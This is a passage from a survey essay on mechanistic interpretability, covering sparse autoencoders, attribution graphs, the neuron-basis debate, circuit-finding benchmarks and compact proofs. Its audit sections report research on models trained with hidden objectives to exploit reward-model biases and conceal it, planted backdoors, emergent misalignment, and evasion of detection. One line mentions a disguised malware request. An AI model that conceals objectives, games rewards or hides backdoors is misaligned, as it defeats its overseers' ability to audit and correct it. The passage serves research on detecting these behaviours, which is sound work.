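with the directions held at a fixed length. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy x using a dense mixture of features that is no easier to interpret than the neurons were.

The rebuilt activation x̂ never exactly matches x, and the error x − x̂ can matter a great deal. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made the model's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. That estimate was for one autoencoder in one layer, and a circuit of features needs several autoencoders. The conversion into compute is rough, as other researchers pointed out in reply.

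The penalty also affects which features the dictionary learns. Suppose the first two features in the three-feature example often occur together. A dictionary with the three original directions must use both at strength 1 to rebuild (0.5, 0.87), which gives a penalty of 2λ. Adding a fourth entry for (0.5, 0.87) reduces the penalty to λ, because that entry is enough on its own. The larger dictionary therefore has the lower loss, even if every later layer of the network treats the two features separately.

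### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes what an activation contains. Tracing a circuit also requires knowing how the features in one layer produce those in the next, which the MLP's non-linear functions make hard to determine. A transcoder addresses this by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If a₁ is the list of feature strengths at layer 1, a₂ the list at layer 2, and so on, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

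ŷ_ℓ = W_{1→ℓ} a₁ + W_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + W_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions gives a "replacement model" whose parts are easier to understand. The group trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The replacement is far from exact. In the research model, the replacement with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard: the original was right on all of them, but with less than 80% confidence. The average normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% in the research model and 21.7% in Haiku, and errors in early layers can compound in later ones.

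To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a correction wherever the transcoder is wrong, and they freeze the original model's attention patterns. The corrected replacement matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, but only because they built it to do so. With attention frozen, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (or "error nodes") and the output. The graph does not explain why each head attends to the positions it does.

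Error nodes have no inputs and no interpretation, so the explanation stops there. In one example graph for the research model, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest began at error nodes. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the figure for the same prompt was 37%. The full graphs can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

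The companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". The graph contained a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a direct route from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

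This is good evidence that an intermediate step exists on this prompt, but it doesn't show how common such steps are. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their case studies from these successes. They say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In about half the rhyming poems they studied, they found features for a planned rhyme word before the start of the line. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

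Some of the failures have known causes. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why a head attended there, which is the interesting part. According to a follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which extends the graphs to attention, this omission had made them useless for many prompts. In another case, someone disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the group could not trace the source of the refusal. This is worrying for safety uses, since attackers choose unusual inputs on purpose.

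Researchers outside Anthropic can repeat at least the procedure. Neuronpedia reports that several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs for open models.

### From the replacement model to the network

A replacement model can give the right outputs by a different mechanism. The two absolute-value networks are an extreme case, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals 2 ReLU(x) − x for every input. If the first network replaced the second, a graph of the replacement at x = −3 would show a neuron sending 3 to the output. In the original skip network, the 3 comes through the skip connection and the hidden neuron outputs 0.

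Cross-layer transcoders are partly protected against this because training compares them with the original network at every layer. In the skip network, comparing the two at the hidden layer would reveal the difference. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even zero error on all the training text would not guarantee the same mechanism, or the same behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

To measure the problem, they made the same change inside both models. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A separate test compared the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another with the effect of actually removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore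 useful for choosing the next experiment, but much less reliable for describing a long chain of steps.

The cross-layer design can introduce its own distortion. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with one transcoder per layer has a path through seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapses them into the first layer. This makes the graph easier to follow, but if the original model builds up the signal over several layers, the graph wrongly places that process in the first layer.

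Interventions can correct some of these errors, but not every successful intervention is informative. Lindsey and colleagues explain that, up to a chosen layer, their procedure holds activations at the values the graph predicts, so agreement about direct effects before that layer is automatic. They put the most weight on changes in the model's actual output.

The dictionary's level of detail is also a problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. The features became more specialised as the dictionary grew. In other cases, a general feature excludes what a specialised one covers, so it represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". My fourth direction in the three-feature example would be a small example of the same tendency, since a specific entry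 can reduce the penalty.

A feature's absence from a dictionary is also weak evidence that the network lacks the corresponding variable, so a failed search can't show that a mechanism is absent. For example, if an activation consists of two numbers, p and q, later layers can use p + q just as easily as either number alone. But a dictionary with entries for only p and q can still reconstruct the activation perfectly.

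Feature labels can also be wrong. Researchers can rarely check a feature on every relevant input, but they can for addition of two numbers from 0 to 99, because there are only 10,000 such sums. When Ameisen and colleagues did so, they found that they had mislabelled some features by relying on text examples. They had labelled one feature "the answer ends in 5", but it responded specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be more common for vaguer concepts, such as different kinds of refusal.

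### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In 2025, Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to randomly initialised transformers and found apparently interpretable features. These transformers had no learned mechanisms, so such features are poor evidence of a mechanism.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) builds a general argument on results of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests on pure noise give about 50 positive results.

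The paper does the same with BERT, an older language model, after randomising all its weights. The researchers fed it 300 film reviews and compared its averaged activations with whether each review was positive or negative. Several directions in the activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% level, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than guessing. A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The classifier's result is harder to deal with, because a random network scrambles its input but still preserves information about the words, which a classifier can pick up.

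The same explanation may apply to some of the features in random transformers, although this is a conjecture. If so, those features are real properties of the text that happen to be recoverable from the activations. The random-network result undermines the further inference that a trained network computes the features recovered from its activations. It doesn't show that all features from trained networks are spurious, because a trained network could contain both spurious and genuine ones.

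The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives. An analyst runs the whole method on the trained network and on, say, 20 randomised copies. If the trained network scores higher than all of them, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, just under 5%. Randomising only one block, or using a half-trained version of the model instead, tests more specific alternatives. On classifiers like the one above, the test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

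Beating a random network is a low bar, as the paper acknowledges. Its deeper concern is identifiability. It describes an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The risk of an explanation e is its average error,

L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

and the task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore. If the skip network is the target and the two absolute-value formulas are the allowed explanations, questions about ordinary outputs leave both formulas with zero risk, so the task is not identifiable. Adding a question about the output with the hidden neurons set to zero makes it identifiable.

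The framework separates two possible explanations for Paulo and Belrose's 2025 finding that sparse autoencoders learn different dictionaries when trained from different random seeds. The differences might be estimation error, in which case more data or better training would bring the dictionaries together. Or several dictionaries might reconstruct the activations equally well, in which case no amount of data of the same kind would single one out, and the framework paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. Under either explanation, a single training run cannot support the claim that a particular dictionary is *the* set of features the network uses.

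The paper's proposals apply to testing hypotheses, not to exploratory work. It also argues that even if a network really does implement one particular algorithm, whatever the statistics show, anyone who wants to recover that algorithm still needs evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates.

### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because they believed neurons were too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish that belief as one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, but he now thinks it was a mistake. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reexamines the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. *Zoom In* had presented a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata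 now says that no later neuron recovers that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

He argues that the last layer of InceptionV1 was illegible because of the model's architecture and weak interpretability tools. After retraining the model at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary architectural improvements, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as cars instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated concepts. This directly challenges superposition, which predicts that neurons will combine unrelated concepts when a model has too few neurons to represent each one separately.

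Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the remaining odd combinations, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who examined it only after training.

Cammarata's figures for language models are rougher. A modern neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts the two signs, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Older estimates were far lower. An OpenAI project he started in 2023 rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend heavily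 on judgements about how to treat weak activations and what counts as one thing.

A more systematic study followed from Goodfire in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the "experts". They reported three main results:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%.
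- Most neurons had a single role, or one role that greatly outweighed the others in its effect on the model.
- Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, compared with random text. When it simulated the neuron token by token where activations were strong, the simulation recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

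The stronger an activation was, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely the group could describe it. These are better tests than picking out a few striking examples. But a comparison with random text does not show that neurons are special, because a description of an arbitrary direction in the activations might also pass. Showing that neurons are special requires random directions as a control, which Tigges and colleagues include in their study of what neurons compute.

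Others had already narrowed the gap between neurons and learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output, where the neurons are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's effect too, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful and complete on choosing between singular and plural verbs. It matched the circuits built from autoencoder features and didn't need their error terms. Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, had found that transcoders did much better than neurons on all their measures. Their neuron baseline kept only activations above a threshold, and their measures included automated interpretability scores, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

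In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Its inputs make it look like a mixture of concepts, but in both cases it raises the score of "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they use neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

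Sceptics have mostly asked how far these results extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to stay within Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons that had to stay active rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number also rose in the other three families of ordinary models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% for the Qwen model leaves out an expert that is active on every token. Including that expert and ranking all the active neurons together raises the share the model must keep to 12%.

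inneratom-ai also found that part of the apparent tidiness in two other mixture-of-experts models comes from the router. Expert neurons look selective on the tokens that the router sends them, but when a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model. None of this refutes the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But it does make "sparse" less reassuring, because an explanation of a single token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

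The choice of text could matter as much. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire results came from, and proposes testing on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

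Older evidence also counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components (directions found by a standard statistical method) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. This is compatible with Cammarata's account if newer architectures explain the improvement, but it suggests that only some networks have legible neurons.

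Superposition might also occur in one part of a transformer but not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. She argues that overlapping features in the neurons would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. This seems plausible, and it would mean that researchers could study MLP layers through their neurons but might still need learned features for the residual stream.

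### What neurons would change for verification

Suppose someone proves that a replacement model's score for a forbidden token stays below 5 on every input in some domain. To extend this result to the original model, they must also prove that the two models' scores never differ by more than some ε on that domain. The original model's score then stays below 5 + ε. The transcoder studies do not establish such a bound. Haiku's reconstruction error of 21.7% is an average over ordinary text, and some inputs will have much larger errors.

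This step is unnecessary with neurons. "This neuron's activation is never above 0 on inputs that satisfy P" is a statement about the original network's weights, and a solver could in principle work on it directly. The advantage shrinks if the explanation ignores weak activations. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations again produces an approximation of the network, with a loss that is 2.9% higher on average. Neurons cover only the MLP layers, so attention heads need a separate explanation.

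The descriptions would remain informal. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. To verify "this neuron is active only on text about Colorado", one would first have to define which strings of tokens are about Colorado, and the responses to tornadoes would then make the claim false. A description that omits tornadoes could still score well on sampled text, because few passages would reveal the mistake.

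## Tests on networks whose structure is known or deliberately simple

Counting the parts that a circuit search wrongly includes or misses requires a network whose mechanism is already known. An analyst can check whether a proposed IOI circuit predicts the results of interventions, but she can't count these errors because nobody has an independent record of which heads belong in the circuit.

Researchers usually express such counts as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the selected connections that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's connections that the method selected. If the true circuit has 10 connections and a method returns 8, of which 6 are right, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Low precision adds irrelevant connections to an explanation, but low recall is worse for verification, because a missed connection could be the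 other route that a structural claim rules out.

### Building a network around a circuit

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The compiler decides where each step of the program goes in the network, so the circuit is known exactly. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can compute. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP marks each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head averages these values over all positions up to the current one. For the input "x a x", the outputs are 1, 1/2 and 2/3.

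Compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones, however. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. The weights are also regular enough for another network to translate them back into code. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network that recovered the exact program in more than 30% of test cases and a program with the same behaviour in more than 70%. A method that works well on compiled networks could therefore still fail on trained ones.

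Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to contain a chosen circuit. They started from interchange intervention training. During training, this method carries out the exchanges used in causal abstraction and penalises the network whenever its output then differs from the algorithm's.

This leaves a loophole, as a variant of their example shows. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2 and the component a is supposed to hold x. A network with two further components, b = x and c = −x, could compute 3a + b + c + 2. Replacing a with its value from another input always gives the predicted result, because b and c cancel. But b and c are supposed to be idle, and replacing b alone with its value from x = 4 changes the output at x = 1 from 5 to 8.

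The group's stricter version also swaps values in the components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. InterpBench contains 86 networks trained this way, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Compared with compiled networks, these networks have weights distributed much more like those of ordinary networks. Their accuracy also changed more like that of ordinary networks when the group removed the components that a search method had rejected.

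This realism makes the circuit less certain. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until the models passed every exchange test on a validation set of random inputs. This is excellent evidence, but it shows agreement only on a sample. Components outside the circuit may vary on inputs unlike those in training, and even on familiar inputs they may add a constant to the output.

The method doesn't always work, either. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried it on 30 more programs in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, and 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. They also found that InterpBench is less varied than its size suggests, and set aside 48 of its networks because these had the same circuits as eight others.

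### How much of a known circuit do search methods find?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the best-known comparison of methods. It has two tracks, covers four tasks and five models, and mostly does not rely on known circuits. In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's components or connections by importance. The benchmark then builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking and measures the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. The best-performing methods were those that use gradients to estimate the effects of patching and those that learn which connections to keep.

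The other track tests methods for locating a given variable inside a model. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns directions from examples of the variable, performed best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

A shared task later in 2025 improved on both sets of results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped. For locating variables, the large gains came from more flexible, non-linear ways of translating activations. That flexibility makes the gains harder to interpret, for the same reason that an arbitrarily complicated matching makes causal abstraction trivial.

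Faithfulness scores can't show whether a method has found the right connections. Tan and colleagues checked this directly on 16 networks with known circuits. They also introduced a method that learns from 25 other networks what circuit connections look like, then scores the connections of a new network. Its median AUROC was 0.946. AUROC is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen circuit connection scores higher than a randomly chosen connection outside the circuit, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

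Even at an AUROC of 0.946, many irrelevant connections can outrank true ones, because the median true circuit contained only 5.7% of the connections. In a network with 262 connections, 15 of them in the circuit, about 13 of the 247 irrelevant connections would outrank the average true one, nearly as many as the circuit contains.

The table shows the results when Tan and colleagues limited each method to the number of connections in the true circuit. Precision and recall are medians over the 16 networks. The last column is the mean area under the faithfulness curve. A higher value means that circuits of various sizes preserve more of the network's behaviour.

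| Method | Precision | Recall | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (removes connections one at a time) | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.956 |
| Attribution patching (estimates effects from gradients) | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.831 |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.945 |
| Learned selection from known circuits (the new method) | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.820 |
| Subnetwork probing, by connection (learns what to keep) | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.952 |
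| PGExplainer, adapted from another field | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.894 |
| Subnetwork probing, by component | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.861 |

Even the best method missed more than 40% of the true connections in the median case. Subnetwork probing by connection preserved behaviour almost as well as ACDC and far better than plain attribution patching, yet it found fewer of the true connections than either. The last column averages over many circuit sizes, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two. Still, the results are a reason for caution about ranking methods by faithfulness, which is usually the only option on ordinary models.

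Keeping more connections improves recall. Attribution patching with averaged gradients reached a median recall of 100% when it kept a tenth of all connections, though only 29% of those belonged to the circuit. That could be acceptable to an auditor who wants to miss nothing. But it is hard to know how many connections to keep when the circuit is unknown, and a method with a median recall of 100% could still miss connections in nearly half of the cases.

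These networks are also tiny. The largest of the 16 had 1,520 connections between components. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to this semi-synthetic setting, and they know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

### Transformers trained to have few connections

Another approach lets training determine the mechanism but forces the result to be simple. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

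The group wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the circuit, the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when every other part was fixed at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with similar overall prediction quality.

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one early neuron is active on any quotation mark, and another has opposite signs for single and double quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the prediction. Each step corresponds to a few individual weights, whereas an attribution graph for Haiku requires a separately trained transcoder.

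Another circuit determines how many brackets close a nested list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole context. This led to the prediction that a long enough list would dilute the average and make the model underestimate the depth, which it did.

The main cost is efficiency. Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Larger models did give a better trade-off between ability and circuit size. But nobody would build a leading model this way at that price. Sparsity also does not amount to proof, since the search for each circuit relied on sampled prompts and average values, although a smaller circuit leaves less to check. (Other researchers have rebuilt a GPT-2-scale model specifically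 so that a solver can check it.)

To learn about existing models, the group trained sparse models together with "bridges", learned maps that translate activations between the sparse model and a dense one at each layer. They could then change an interpretable part of the sparse model, such as the one for the type of quotation mark, and translate the change into the dense model. In the few cases they tried, the dense model's predictions moved in the expected direction, which suggests that the two models have related representations. But the translation is approximate, as with transcoders, and these results were preliminary.

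### Audits of language models with planted behaviours

Researchers can't specify the whole mechanism of a large language model, but they can train a behaviour into it and see whether someone else finds it. This provides less ground truth than InterpBench does, because the researchers know what they trained the model to do but usually not which components do it.

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. The training data included invented documents about supposed biases in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases, including some it had encountered only in the documents, and to conceal that it did so.

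The three teams that identified the objective had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team, which failed, could only query the model. Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did searching the training data, which contained documents describing the biases outright. The result therefore shows the value of access more clearly than the value of interpretability.

Later tools depend less on access to the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Automated auditors with these descriptions did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to its training data. Training rewards accurate reconstruction,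 which doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true.

The neuron-based audits that Shone and Dunlap published in November 2026 rely on a different kind of access. They compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, the version from before fine-tuning. Their test models had three kinds of planted behaviour:

- backdoors, which a trigger in the prompt activates
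- emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from outputs that seem unrelated to them

Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model identifies neurons behind the trained behaviour, and auditing methods built on this comparison search the weights for that behaviour. The comparison narrows the search greatly because it rules out anything that fine-tuning did not change.

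Fine-tuning probably makes the search easier still. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic shifts a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding that shift back to the activations makes the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data, so an auditor can learn the topic without finding the trigger or the mechanism.

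### Does the way a behaviour was planted matter?

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in two small open models of about a billion parameters each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods to produce 61 models, and adjusted the training so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often. Otherwise, a method might seem to make a quirk easy to detect only because it made the quirk stronger.

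One of the seven methods was meant to resemble how a quirk might arise naturally. The group altered some of the data in a stage of the model's original training instead of fine-tuning a finished model. They also made 96 further models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" that already has the quirk.

They then tried several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An automated investigator using the oracles found the right quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones. The rate fell to 5.6% for distilled models whose teacher had learned its quirk from pairs of better and worse answers. Quirks built into the original training were also among the hardest to find in nearly every comparison that used oracles or steering,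 which adds vectors to a model's activations.

As a possible explanation, Szablewski and colleagues conjecture that narrow fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves its own trace. A student may not pick up that trace, because it learns the quirk from answers that otherwise sound like its teacher's normal writing. Mixing in unrelated data, a common way to make planted behaviours more realistic, had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons with oracles, detection became substantially harder in two, easier in two, and stayed about the same in four.

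The strongest results generally required a reference model for comparison. A developer may well keep earlier versions of its own model, but subtracting one version from the next wouldn't necessarily isolate an undesired behaviour that emerged gradually over months of training. Outside auditors may have no reference model.

The study is limited because a quirk about submarines in a small model may be a poor stand-in for deception in a large one, and because distillation is not more natural than fine-tuning in every respect. But it does establish that a detection rate depends on how a behaviour was planted as much as on the tool. Two models can show the same quirk equally often, yet the quirk can be several times easier for an auditor to find in one than in the other. A high score on one set of planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool would detect behaviours that nobody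 planted.

### What a failed search is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden quirk, and she uses a tool that finds such quirks 41.1% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of a quirk drops only to 37%. With a detection rate of 16.3%, it drops only to 46%. This calculation assumes that the tool would detect the quirk she is worried about as often as it detects planted ones, and the distilled models undermine that assumption.

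A failed search would be more informative if the auditor had better tools or combined several. But a detection rate is an average over planted behaviours, so even a high rate doesn't justify a claim of absence, which requires ruling out every mechanism that could produce the behaviour. An adversary can also choose a mechanism to evade the tools. Cryptographers have proved under standard assumptions that, in certain kinds of network, an adversary can plant a backdoor that no efficient search will find.

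Removing knowledge from a model raises the same problem in practice. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous facts, then check that it no longer answers questions about them. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying individual neurons helped them show how. If they had found nothing, the models might still have contained the knowledge in a form that they could not detect from those neurons.

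## Proofs built from reverse-engineered weights

If a search finds no mechanism, the network may still contain one that the tool missed, and a proof has to account for any such mechanism without finding it. One way is to assume that every unexplained part of the network pushes the output as far as it can toward a wrong answer, and show that the network still gives the right one.

Gross and colleagues built proofs of this kind for their small transformers that return the largest of four integers. They wanted compact proofs, which use knowledge of a model's mechanism and so need far less computation than running the model on every input.

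### A program and a theorem

A compact proof combines a program with a theorem. The program, C, takes a model's weights and computes a number. The theorem says that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy:

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M, for every model M of the given architecture

Jason Gross, who led the work, said in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025) that the group wrote C in ordinary machine-learning software and proved the theorem with pen and paper.

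The theorem covers every model, including models that work quite differently from the one the analyst had in mind. If C returns 0.95, the model is right on at least 95% of inputs, even if the analyst has misunderstood it. A misunderstanding usually makes C return a number close to 0. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it is true of any model and therefore useless.

A program that always returns 0 is sound and requires no computation. A program that runs the model on every input returns the exact accuracy but requires the most computation. Running an accurate model on half of the inputs gives a bound of about 50%. A program that uses an understanding of the model should give a better bound for the same amount of computation. Because the theorem is short, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs. They leave out the time they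 spent studying the model, since a compact proof only has to be quick to check.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, whatever its source. A tight bound indicates that the explanation is accurate, and a proof that takes little compute to check indicates that the explanation is simple. Gross sees a use for this in automated interpretability. A language model can label neurons with plausible descriptions that are wrong, but it cannot get a sound program to certify a higher accuracy than the network has.

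To make the program sound, the group used what they call pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts of the model with whichever of their possible values hurt its performance most, rather than with their averages as in mean ablation. If the model still gives the right answer, it will do so whatever those parts actually do.

### How the models find the largest number

Each model has one attention head and no MLP. The score of each possible answer is the sum of what the head copies to the last position and what the last token contributes through the direct path around the head.

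Gross and colleagues found the same mechanism in all 151 of their models. The attention a token receives depends almost entirely on its size. Adding 1 to a token raises its attention score by about 1.24 on average, and attention is proportional to e^score, so each integer receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. The head then copies what it attends to. When it attends only to one token, that token's output score is about 21.7 higher than the other answers' scores on average. The direct path is much weaker, with entries of about 2.5. The order of the tokens hardly matters.

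On the input 12, 40, 7, 39, the small tokens receive almost no attention, while 40 receives 77.5% and 39 receives 22.5%. At average copying strength, 40 beats 39 by (0.775 − 0.225) × 21.7, or about 11.9, a lead the direct path is too weak to overturn. But on the input 40, 39, 39, 39, the three copies of 39 together receive 46.6% of the attention, and the lead of 40 shrinks to about 1.5. The difficult inputs are therefore those with several copies of a close runner-up.

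Copying also fails for the smallest tokens, up to about 6, but this does little harm because all four tokens are that small in only about 1 in 7,000 inputs.

### Covering 16.8 million inputs with fewer cases

A short algebraic argument shows why C can skip most inputs. Suppose the largest token, the last token and one wrong answer are fixed. The head's output is an average weighted by attention, so multiplying the difference between the right and wrong answers' scores by the total weight, which is positive, gives a sum with one term for each token in the input. The right answer scores higher than the wrong one if this sum is positive.

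For the input 40, 7, 12, 5, let A be the combined terms of the largest token, 40, and the last token, 5. Let g(7) and g(12) be the terms of the other two. Then:

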